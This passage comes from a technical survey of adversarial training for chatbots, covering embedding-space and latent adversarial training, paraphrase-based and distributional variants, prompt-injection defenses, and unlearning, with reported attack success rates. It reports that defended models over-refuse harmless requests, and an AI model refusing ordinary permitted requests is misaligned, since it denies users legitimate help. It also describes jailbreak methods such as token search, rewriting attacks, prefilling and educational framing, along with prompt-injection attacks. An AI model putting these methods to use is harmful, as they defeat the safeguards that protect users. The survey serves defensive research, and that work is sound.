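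During training, an adversary may move each embedded example Wx_i by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the original inputs, moving each of the last M examples by up to ρ. This imitates someone who adds an adversarial string to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under the test attack satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

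The σ_i are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Since ε appears only in the denominator, training with a larger budget lowers the bound. The effect depends heavily on scale. If W stays fixed and σ_min is 1, an ε of 1 halves the first term, but an ε of 0.05 lowers it by about six parts in a million.

The largest singular value of the matrix W, σ_max, also gives a reason to expect this kind of result. W can stretch a change of length ρ to at most σ_max·ρ. If ε is at least that large, the adversary in training could make every change available to the adversary at test time, so training in embedding space is a relaxation of the input attack.

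This reasoning doesn't carry over to a chatbot, because the test adversary in the theory can move its inputs by arbitrarily small amounts. A chatbot's attacker has to swap or add whole tokens, and a swap moves an embedding by the full distance between two tokens, usually far more than the budgets CAT uses. The bound falls as ε grows, but this doesn't prove that the actual error falls, and a constant term remains however large ε gets. The proof also concerns a model trained on a simplified upper estimate of the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.

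Fu and Wang ran experiments on six real chatbots but fixed ε at 0.05, so the experiments do not test the predicted effect of changing ε. Xhonneux and colleagues varied ε on a Gemma model but described the result inconsistently. In their main text, they associate larger values of ε with more robustness and less general ability, but in their appendix they report the opposite trend.

Fu and Wang tested another implication of the bound, that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. They added a penalty on the spread of these values to CAT. On Llama-2, the success rate of token search fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, while the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. On Vicuna, token search became slightly more successful, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model rose from 36.7% to 65.1%. On Llama-3.1, that share fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.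 The penalty may not have caused the gain on Vicuna, because the new method also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, where CAT used 0.5. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

The theory thus offers a reason why training on embeddings could protect against changes to inputs in a setting without discrete tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether this training protects chatbots against adversarial text.

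### Moving the perturbations to other prompts

A bounded perturbation stays close to one prompt in embedding space. A reworded request can mean the same thing but be far away, so training near the original wording may not cover it. *MixAT* tested this by comparing CAT with training on paraphrases written by a language model using 40 persuasion strategies. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B for 40 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of seven kinds of attack succeeded, including asking directly.

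| Training | Token search | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT and paraphrases, applied separately | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Perturbations around paraphrases | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

CAT defended much better against token search, while paraphrase training defended much better against rewriting. The best result in the table came from perturbing the embeddings of the paraphrases, which gives each perturbation a new starting point. This beat using the two methods separately in the same training by only three requests on Zephyr, but by five on Llama-3-8B, where 25% of requests remained breakable. Adding some token search to the training lowered the share of breakable requests further, to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama-3-8B, but took about eight times as much compute.

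The attacks also had to be updated as the model changed during training. When the researchers generated all of them in advance on the original model, the share of requests that an attack could break roughly doubled.

Part of this robustness comes from refusing too much. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Zephyr originally complied with 98.8%, compared with 50% after CAT and 74% after training on perturbed paraphrases. On Llama-3-8B, training on perturbed paraphrases reduced compliance more than CAT did, to 40% compared with 48.4%. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless compliance with harmless requests is also measured.

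Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain the gaps in CAT by distinguishing two ways adversarial training can fail. It may not find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent what people will write. Better optimization helps only with the first problem. They point to models that resist elaborate attack strings but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

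To remedy this, they generated more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might have led to that answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, kept the 16 that worked best against the model being trained, and applied CAT to those. They called this distributional adversarial training.

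On Llama-3-8B, ordinary CAT reduced the success rate of token search to 4% and blocked every plain request, but prompts written by the diffusion model succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 98% before any training. The new method, which combines training on these generated prompts with perturbations, reduced this to 32%. Training on the prompts without perturbations reduced it to 23%, but an attack that tries many random alterations of a prompt succeeded 88% of the time. Only the combined method resisted both attacks, though at least one attack still succeeded for 36% of behaviors.

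The 32% probably makes this training look more effective than it is, because the same method generated the training and test prompts. CAT was not trained on such prompts, so the finding that it gave almost no protection against them still holds. The improvement also depended on how effective the training prompts were, not just on how many there were. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behavior made the model robust to 39% of the diffusion attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective and 46% for a single effective one.

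In these experiments, Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity, so only the number of gradient steps limited the attack. The permitted set then contained the embeddings of every prompt of the same length, as a true relaxation requires. CAT still missed the prompts written by the diffusion model. Removing the bound did not make the search cover other wordings, because a few gradient steps from a training prompt end up near that prompt.

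### Comparing the results

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) changes how much each example counts but leaves the prompts and perturbations as they were. Ordinary CAT averages the adversarial loss over all examples. The paper's method, WARDEN, gives example i a weight proportional to exp(L_i/τ), where L_i is the example's loss and τ is a number that the method adjusts during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight when τ is 1 and 55% when τ is 10.

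This lowered the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10% to 5.6% for CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version lowered the rate to 0% with CAT but answered only 65% of simple harmless questions. Another reduced the rate from 6.3% to 4.5% with little loss of general ability.

A CAT success rate of 10% on Mistral looks incompatible with the 77.5% that Xhonneux and colleagues measured for PAIR. The explanation is that Zhang and colleagues averaged over plain requests, human-written attacks, a genetic search and token search, and left out PAIR and the other rewriting attacks. The choice of measure has a large effect on how well CAT appears to transfer to text:

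| Source | Model and measure | No defense | CAT | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Mistral-7B, PAIR | 90% | 77.5% | – |
| *MixAT* | Zephyr-7B, at least one of seven attacks | 100% | 67.5% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, average of four attacks | 85.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, at least one of five attacks | 100% | 88% | 36% |

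The same attack can have different success rates in different papers. On Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, PAIR succeeded 70% of the time in *MixAT* and 13% of the time in tests by Hu and colleagues. On the undefended model, it succeeded 67.5% of the time in *MixAT* and 30% of the time in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The two groups used different requests and different judges, so comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers.

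Within each paper, CAT protects well against optimized strings, but the two papers that also moved the perturbations to other wordings got much better results than CAT against reworded requests.

### A negative result on prompt injection

All these experiments concerned harmful requests from the user. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried training with embedding attacks to defend against prompt injection, a different threat in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI system reads while working for someone else. The system should finish the user's task and ignore the hidden instruction.

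The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B and training examples whose text already contained injected instructions. They added ten soft-prompt positions to each example, initialized them with common words such as "the" and "and", and optimized them to make the model follow the injection. They tried three placements: in random gaps within the injection, between sentences, and at the end. They tried each placement with five and with ten optimization steps, for six configurations in total. They then used DPO, a preference loss, to train the model to favor the answer that ignored the injection.

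None of the six embedding attacks did better than training on the fixed text alone. Fixed attacks at test time succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on the fixed text alone, and 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after training with the embedding attacks. Ten steps always gave better security than five, but general ability fell. The version with ten steps and positions between sentences tied for the best security of the six, but accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

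The difference in task could be part of the explanation, though nobody has tested this directly. The same refusal is a good response to every harmful request, and the drop in compliance with harmless requests suggests that CAT relies partly on refusing more broadly. Broader refusal does not help against an injection, because the model still has to complete the user's task. The hidden instruction may also be one that the model should follow if the user had typed it, in which case it is an attack only because of where it appears. An embedding that makes the instruction more persuasive may teach the model little about why its location matters.

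The attack and the loss changed along with the task. CAT perturbs every token of a request within a bound, whereas these attacks added ten new vectors and left the existing text unchanged. In CAPO, the frozen reference model receives the request without the adversary's perturbation, but in the DPO loss it receives the text with the injection included. Chen and colleagues argue that this keeps the trained model close to insecure behavior. They replaced this feature in their main method but kept it in the embedding experiments.

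The measure itself is an even bigger problem. The fixed test attacks insert an instruction into the data using set templates, much as the fixed training examples do. Text training had already reduced their success from 98.1% to 1.8%, leaving almost no room for improvement. The same model failed badly against adaptive attacks, which keep revising an injection until it works. Another of the paper's experiments used the same DPO loss but searched for strong text injections during training:

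| Training with the DPO loss | Fixed attacks | Adaptive genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Text search during training | 2.3% | 29.2% |
| Soft-prompt positions | 2.2% to 7.0% | Not reported |

The text search cut the success of adaptive attacks by two thirds, but it would also look like a failure if judged by fixed attacks alone. The best embedding configurations scored about the same on fixed attacks, and they could be much better or no better than fixed text against an adaptive attacker. The comparison therefore can't establish that embedding attacks are worse for prompt injection, let alone that the task makes them worse. It does show that some configurations lost substantial general ability with no measured gain in security.

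Chen and colleagues used text for the rest of their work, partly because attackers in their setting can supply only text. Their search tried 240 candidate injections for each training example and took 18 hours on 16 processors. They then used the injections it found to train a larger model without searching again. When they trained with their own loss instead of DPO, the genetic search succeeded against the two models only 12.3% and 13.3% of the time. Researchers moved to embeddings mainly because searching over text during training took too much computation, but that reason is weaker when a developer can run the search once and reuse the results.

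## Attacks and training on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the residual stream at one or more later layers. It has made chatbots much harder to attack with text than ordinary refusal training has. But in the one experiment that separates the effect of perturbing embeddings from that of perturbing later layers, the embeddings account for most of that gain. The evidence that perturbing later layers helps is weaker than the usual argument for it suggests.

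### Where the perturbation enters

Suppose the adversary attacks layer 8 of a 32-layer model. Let f be the part of the model up to that layer and g the part after it. Then f turns an input x into latent states f(x), g turns those states into a prediction, and the whole model computes g(f(x)). Casper and colleagues write ordinary adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

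and LAT as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The formulas differ only in where δ enters. Training on perturbed embeddings is the case where f only looks up the embeddings.

Since δ has no effect on f, the adversary's gradient only has to pass through g. The developer's update still changes the weights of both f and g, because the loss also depends on f(x). LAT can therefore change how the model forms its latent states as well as how it uses them.

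After training, the model runs normally on text, without perturbations. Casper and colleagues explain that they wanted to prepare it for inputs its developers had not thought of, not to defend it against an attacker who can reach the activations.

### One training step

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied LAT to chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. Each of their training examples has a request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. A training step goes as follows:

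1. Run the model on the request and add a perturbation δ to the residual stream at the chosen layers.
2. Compute how likely the model now is to give the harmful answer and the refusal.
3. Move δ in the direction that favors the harmful answer, shorten it if it exceeds ε, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Keep the final δ in place and update the weights to favor the refusal.
5. Remove δ and train on ordinary conversations, so that the model stays useful.

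Writing s for f(x), the adversary minimizes

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid s+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(c \mid s+\delta)\big)$$

and the developer minimizes

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log P(c \mid s+\delta) - \log\big(1-P(r \mid s+\delta)\big)$$

which is the same loss with the two answers exchanged. The last term resembles the "away" term in continuous adversarial training (CAT), but it can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the model gives the harmful answer no probability at all.

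For step 5, the researchers trained Llama-2 to reproduce good answers to ordinary prompts. With Llama-3, they instead penalized any change from the original model's predicted probabilities on those prompts, measured by KL divergence. They found that the penalty generally preserved the model's abilities better. One possible reason is that the answers in a public dataset may be worse than those a capable model would already give.

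### What the adversary aims for

An untargeted adversary tries to raise the loss on the good answer, regardless of what the model says instead. A targeted adversary tries to obtain a particular bad answer. Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, while Sheshadri and colleagues mostly used targeted ones.

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 90%, gives the harmful answer with probability 5%, and produces nonsense the rest of the time. The adversary can choose between two perturbations:

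| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Perturbation A | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Perturbation B | 20% | 75% | 5% |

The loss on the refusal is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 under A and −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.6 under B, so an untargeted adversary picks A. The developer then trains the model not to produce nonsense, which isn't the behavior that matters. A targeted adversary picks B, because it makes the harmful answer much more likely.

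On Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT protected about as well as targeted LAT against most attacks, or slightly worse. It protected much less against token search and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. But it did less damage to the model's general abilities.

Targeted LAT can prepare a model for prompts that nobody foresaw. But the developer needs an example of the bad answer, so they must have some idea of the behavior those prompts would produce.

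### How much a perturbed vector controls

An adversary that can change the vectors inside a model has far more control over the output than one that can change only words. Fort (2025) measured this difference in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*. Fort chose a random string of tokens as the target, then optimized a perturbation with no norm bound to the vectors at the first few token positions until the model produced that exact string or 300 steps had passed.

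The longest string that the attack could force half of the time grew in proportion to the number of positions attacked:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

where a is the number of positions and κ is the number of output tokens that each one controls. On a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, κ was about 24. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion, it was about 120, so changing the vector at a single position could dictate a long paragraph. The attack kept its full strength on the smaller model with up to about 100 tokens between the perturbed position and the output, and then weakened slowly.

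Fort also replaced tokens at the start of the prompt in the 70-million-parameter model. Forcing one output token took about eight replacements, so κ was about 0.12. A perturbed vector therefore controlled about 200 times as much output as a substituted token.

Most of this difference arises because a vector gives the attacker more to adjust than a token does. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits. A vector of 512 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 8,192 bits, or about 525 times as many. Tokens were more effective per bit, though, since the attacker needed about 8 bits of input per bit of output with tokens and 22 with vectors. This makes sense because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The token search was also greedy, choosing one token at a time, so a better search might narrow the 200-fold gap.

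Fort ran all the detailed experiments directly after the embedding layer and only exploratory tests at later layers. The results explain why attacks on vectors are stronger than attacks on tokens, but they don't show that hidden activations give the adversary more control than embeddings do. Because the targets were random strings, a successful attack isn't evidence that the model had any tendency to produce them.

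### Choosing positions, layers and a budget

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream only at the prompt's positions. The adversary's loss depends on the harmful answer and the developer's loss on the refusal, so the two losses use different text after the prompt. A perturbation fitted to one answer would not fit the other. Perturbing the prompt still affects the answer because later positions take in information from earlier ones.

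Casper and colleagues attacked a single layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from attacking several. They settled on four evenly spaced layers, which were 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the 32-layer Llama-2. Each layer had its own budget, but a change at layer 8 also alters the state at layer 16 before the adversary adds anything there. By layer 30, the state may therefore be much further than ε from the one the prompt would normally produce.

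Nobody has a principled way to choose ε. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values in each experiment and kept those that worked. Casper and colleagues observed that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret, unlike the size of a change to a pixel. They also tried letting the adversary make larger changes to neurons whose activations normally vary more, but this made no clear difference.

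Later work has used different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) set ε to 6 and ran 16 attack steps per example. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) set ε to 2 and ran 8 steps. These ε values are not directly comparable because the typical length of an activation vector differs between models and layers.

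Layer numbers don't transfer well between models either. Assogba and colleagues attacked the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 in all their models. Layer 24 is 75% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but 57% through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this problem by placing its attacks at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth.

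These choices can determine whether the method works. In one experiment on removing knowledge from a model, Sheshadri and colleagues found that moving the attack one layer earlier made the adversary so strong that the knowledge could not be removed unless they reduced ε. Casper and colleagues concluded that LAT is less predictable and takes more effort to set up than training on perturbed inputs.

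### The argument from abstraction

The usual reason for attacking hidden activations is that a model represents concepts more abstractly in later layers. A request in English and its Spanish translation share few tokens, but some of their middle-layer activations may be similar. If so, one perturbation in the middle of the model could stand in for many wordings, and training against it might protect against all of them. This would help with CAT's weakness against reworded requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) still gives this argument as the reason to expect LAT to change a model more lastingly than training on inputs.

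Experiments by Casper and colleagues allow a partial test. In three settings, they compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with training on perturbed inputs and with training on random latent perturbations of the same size. For each setting, they trained many models with different budgets and tested them on ordinary data and on types of attack not used in training.

A developer may accept some loss of ordinary accuracy for robustness, so the researchers compared Pareto frontiers. A model is on a method's frontier if no other model trained with that method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A larger area under the frontier means the method offers better trade-offs.

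On images, LAT did much better than input training. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tested it on 18 kinds of attack. Every model on the overall frontier came from LAT, which improved the area under the curve by 68% more than input training did. This doesn't mean that LAT classified 68% more images correctly. Input training was also a weak baseline. It left most models less robust to the 18 attacks than before, because protection against small pixel changes didn't carry over to other kinds of change.

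LAT's advantage nearly disappeared on text classification. The researchers used Redwood's data on injuries in fiction and tested the models on examples that people had written to fool Redwood's classifier. The improvement from LAT was only 1.1% greater than the improvement from training on perturbed embeddings. LAT did better when a developer wanted a balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness, but not at every trade-off between the two.

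The third setting was text generation with Llama-2-7B, which the researchers first trained on a mixture of good and bad text. They then measured how well each method made the model forget the bad text while it trained on good text alone. LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding training on one dataset. On the other, all the methods gave nearly the same trade-off, probably because the good and bad texts were too similar to separate. (The same experiments tested backdoor removal, with mixed results.)

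The choice of layer fits the abstraction argument on images but not on text. In the image classifier, the adversary attacked the last features before the final pooling and classification. In the text classifier, the researchers tried a range of layers and got the best results at layer 3 of 24. For Llama-2, they chose layer 4 of 32. If abstraction were the main benefit, an attack in the middle of the network should do better than one so close to the embeddings.

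Early layers may have an offsetting advantage. A perturbation at layer 3 passes through 21 more layers, so it can affect the computation in more ways than one at a late layer, and training can change more of the model's response to it. The experiments don't show whether this explains the result.

The search over layers may also have helped LAT. Embedding training has only one place to attack, whereas the researchers could choose LAT's layer by its performance, and their layer search on text used the same robustness task as the main comparison. Picking the best of several similar options tends to exaggerate its advantage, and a 1.1% margin is small enough for that to matter.

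### Refusing harmful requests under attack

Unlike Casper and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Their experiment on Llama-2-7B lets readers separate the contribution of each part of the training.

They started with refusal training, which uses unperturbed harmful requests. They then added perturbed embeddings, and finally perturbed activations at four layers. For comparison, they trained the model with R2D2, which searches over tokens. They ran each method with three random seeds.

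They tested six attacks: plain requests, the rewriting attack PAIR, prefilling, two kinds of token search, and a prompt filled with examples of compliance and improved by token search. The table shows success rates for three of them and the average for all six. "Token search" is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | Token search | PAIR | Prefilling | Average of six | MMLU |
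|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 16.8% | 17.7% | 27.7% | 15.2% | 46.4% |
| Refusal training | 21.0% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| R2D2 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 2.9% | 44.1% |
| Refusal training and embeddings | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 44.8% |
| Refusal training, embeddings and LAT | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.6% | 63.8% |
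| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training, embeddings and LAT | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 61.3% |

On Llama-2, refusal training lowered the average attack success rate by 4 percentage points, perturbing embeddings lowered it by another 9.5, and adding LAT lowered it by another 0.6. The effect of adding LAT is small compared with the variation between seeds. For PAIR, the success rate was 3.0% ± 1.2 (standard error) with perturbed embeddings alone and 2.5% ± 0.6 with LAT added. Only token search shows a fairly clear difference, from 1.9% ± 0.3 to 0.7% ± 0.4, though with only three seeds.

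LAT may help more than these results show, because perturbed embeddings had already stopped nearly all the attacks, leaving LAT little to improve. A harder set of attacks would have better tested whether the deeper perturbations help.

On Llama-3, the success rate of token search fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, but refusal training alone had already cut it to 3.9%. PAIR, by contrast, succeeded more often after refusal training than before, and less often only after the researchers added the perturbations. They didn't train a Llama-3 model on perturbed embeddings alone, so the results don't show how much of that gain came from perturbing the deeper layers.

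The training slightly reduced general ability. The full method lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by 2.5 points, whereas refusal training left it unchanged. On Llama-2, adding LAT to embedding training raised the MMLU score slightly but lowered the score on a conversation-quality test from 0.622 to 0.586. Both models still answered more than 96% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, so the low attack success rates don't seem to come from refusing everything.

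LAT also required far less computation than R2D2. Training with embeddings and LAT took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, the same as training with embeddings alone. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many as refusal training. The difference in GPU-hours was smaller, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as many as LAT.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used the automated grader StrongReject for the figures above. When they used the grader from the HarmBench test suite instead, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 rose from 8.9% to 54%, and that of token search from 19.7% to 59.6%. The comparison between training methods stayed much the same. They also checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks StrongReject had marked as successful were false positives.

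The training also left the Llama-3 model vulnerable to simple attacks that require no access to gradients. The researchers found the model relatively difficult to break by hand, but they succeeded by placing a forbidden request in an innocent educational setting.

### Removing knowledge instead of hiding it

Other research suggests that ordinary fine-tuning often teaches a model to suppress a behavior while leaving the ability behind it intact. Sheshadri and colleagues had the more ambitious hope that attacking a model's hidden activations during LAT might reactivate the hidden ability, and that training against the attack might then remove the mechanism responsible.

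They tested this with unlearning, which tries to make a model forget a subject. The adversary perturbs the activations to lower the model's loss on the forgotten text, which helps the model recall it. The developer trains the model to fail at recalling the text despite these perturbations.

One experiment measured Llama-2's familiarity with the Harry Potter books. A fine-tuning method without LAT reduced the score from 53.3% to 4.2%, and LAT reduced it further to 2.7%. LAT made a larger difference when the prompt included a summary of the series to aid recall, lowering the score from 11.6% to 3.9%. The MMLU score fell by 1.7 points.

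Another experiment used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, with a 25% score for guessing. The researchers added LAT to two existing methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, while RMU trains it to replace its activations on that text with a fixed random vector. After unlearning, the researchers retrained each model for up to 20 steps on just two examples of the forgotten material and recorded the best score:

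| Training of Zephyr-7B | Biology questions | After retraining on two examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – | 59.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 56.6% |
| RMU | 31.9% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| RMU with LAT | 25.0% | 43.0% | 58.0% |

Adding LAT to either unlearning method brought the model's score close to that of random guessing. Adding it to gradient ascent also preserved much more of the model's general knowledge. These results are stronger evidence for LAT than the jailbreak results, because each LAT model has a counterpart trained with the same unlearning method but without LAT. They don't show that hidden layers are a better target than embeddings, because the researchers didn't try unlearning with perturbed embeddings alone.

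But the retraining results are evidence that LAT didn't remove the knowledge. Two examples can't teach a model much biology, so most of what returned must already have been in the model. Averaged over both methods and a similar test on cybersecurity, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but left most of it in place. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support the removal hypothesis but don't confirm it.

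### Replication and new uses in 2026

Researchers have since adapted LAT to other goals. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses it to train three models with seven to nine billion parameters not to leak private information. The adversary perturbs the activations to make a leak more likely, and the developer trains the model not to leak despite this. The part of the loss that trains the model to give a safe answer uses unperturbed activations, whereas both parts of the loss use perturbed activations in the jailbreak version.

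*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation for both the developer and the adversary. The developer trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model, and the adversary searches for perturbations in a pruned copy that keeps only the most important neurons. This saves computation as long as those perturbations are also useful for training the full model.

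*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) aims to train models without examples of harmful answers. Earlier LAT work on refusals used between 500 and 4,500 harmful examples, along with at least 150,000 harmless ones. This method instead uses 66 statements about personality traits. The adversary tries to make the model agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. Because the training data contains no harmful requests, such requests can be used to test whether the robustness extends to behavior that nobody specified.

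Assogba and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran an outside test of LAT as a defense against jailbreaks. They trained Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the data from the original LAT work. They compared LAT with their own method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations whenever the model runs. They built the vector with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

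LAT made all four models safer. It made the two Gemma models and Qwen safer than the added vector did at any strength. On Llama-3.1, the two methods were about equally safe, but the added vector preserved the model's usefulness much better. A developer can also adjust the vector's strength at any time, whereas changing the balance between safety and usefulness in a LAT model requires retraining. The comparison isn't exact, since LAT used about twice as much training data.

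These tests measured usefulness with a combination of MMLU, answer fluency, and the ability to follow detailed instructions. Across their experiments, Assogba and colleagues found that stronger protection mainly reduced instruction-following, while general knowledge was often preserved. The small drops in MMLU that Sheshadri and colleagues reported may therefore understate how much LAT reduces usefulness.

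This replication extends the jailbreak results to newer models of similar size, since both sets of experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. It doesn't show whether the depth of the attacked layers matters, because the adversary attacked the embeddings along with three later layers, and the researchers didn't train a version that attacked the embeddings alone.

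## Whether any real input produces the perturbed state

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model on states chosen by gradient search, without checking whether any input could produce them. Recent theorems partly address this by showing that text almost never reproduces a perturbed state exactly. But this is also true of perturbations too small to matter, so an exact match is a poor test of whether a real input could cause the failure. A better test is whether some input produces a state close enough to make the model fail in the same way.

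### What counts as an input

Which states are reachable depends on what a user is allowed to send.

| Access | What the user controls | States the user can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The text of the user's own messages | A finite set |
| Text and the start of the reply | Also the first tokens of the model's answer | A larger finite set |
| Text and images | Also the value of every pixel | A far larger set, with much smaller gaps |
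| Public weights | Everything, including embeddings and activations | Any state |

A text-only service gives users the least control over the model's input. It places the user's message in a template, between the developer's instructions and markers that cue the model to reply, and the user can't change those tokens. The tokenizer also turns each text into one particular token sequence, so a search over arbitrary token sequences can find some that no typed text would produce.

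In a prefilling attack, the user writes the beginning of the model's reply, where a refusal would normally start. Sheshadri and colleagues included prefilling in their tests of LAT. It can produce states that prompts alone cannot, but each of these states still comes from a sequence of tokens.

Images give an attacker finer control than text does. A separate network converts the image into vectors that enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. An attacker with a copy of the model can use its gradients to find a valid input, as with image classifiers.

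When a model's weights are public, anyone can produce any perturbed state by writing the perturbation directly into the hidden activations. Someone who controls only the embeddings has almost as much freedom, as *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proved for the most common transformer design. Each layer in this design adds an update to its input, and the update stays below a fixed size because the layer computes it from a normalized copy of that input.

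Suppose the state is a single number and the update is always between -3 and 3. An input of 7 then gives an output of at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. The output changes continuously as the input goes from 7 to 13, so some input in that range gives exactly 10. The same argument works for any target. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends it to sequences of long vectors. If every layer can produce any output, so can a stack of layers.

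In principle, then, an attacker who can choose every embedding in a prompt can produce any state at the prompt's positions in a later layer, including one found by a latent attack. The theorem doesn't imply that the embeddings are easy to find or close to those of any text. But Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to find embeddings that made GPT-2's outputs spell out 45 chosen texts, including 20 sentences from 2025 news articles that the model could not have seen in training.

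They caution that the result doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts, which can only use vectors from the embedding table. They also prove that when the model's output vector becomes its next input, the second output has to lie within a fixed distance of the first, so an attacker can't produce some pairs of outputs.

### Distinct prompts give distinct states

A text-only user can produce at most one set of states per prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) considered a transformer that starts from random parameters and trains for any finite number of gradient descent steps. They proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts that fit in its context window give different vectors at the last token position. The map from prompts to these vectors is then called injective.

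For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the vector that a model with parameters θ computes at the last position. The proof looks at

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and other very smooth operations, so h is real-analytic, which roughly means that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, a − b is zero only on the line where a equals b, and a point chosen at random in the plane has probability zero of falling on that line.

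The remaining step is to show that h is not zero everywhere, which takes only one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed one by hand, in which an attention head copies information from the first position where the prompts differ. Training doesn't undo the result, because a gradient descent step can stretch and bend parameter space but almost never flattens a region with volume into one with none.

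The theorem treats parameters as exact real numbers. A developer could still cause a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, and rounding could cause one by accident. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis to every layer but notes that computers store parameters on a finite grid, where the guarantee about training doesn't strictly hold.

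Collisions are nonetheless rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end. Von Strauss also found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

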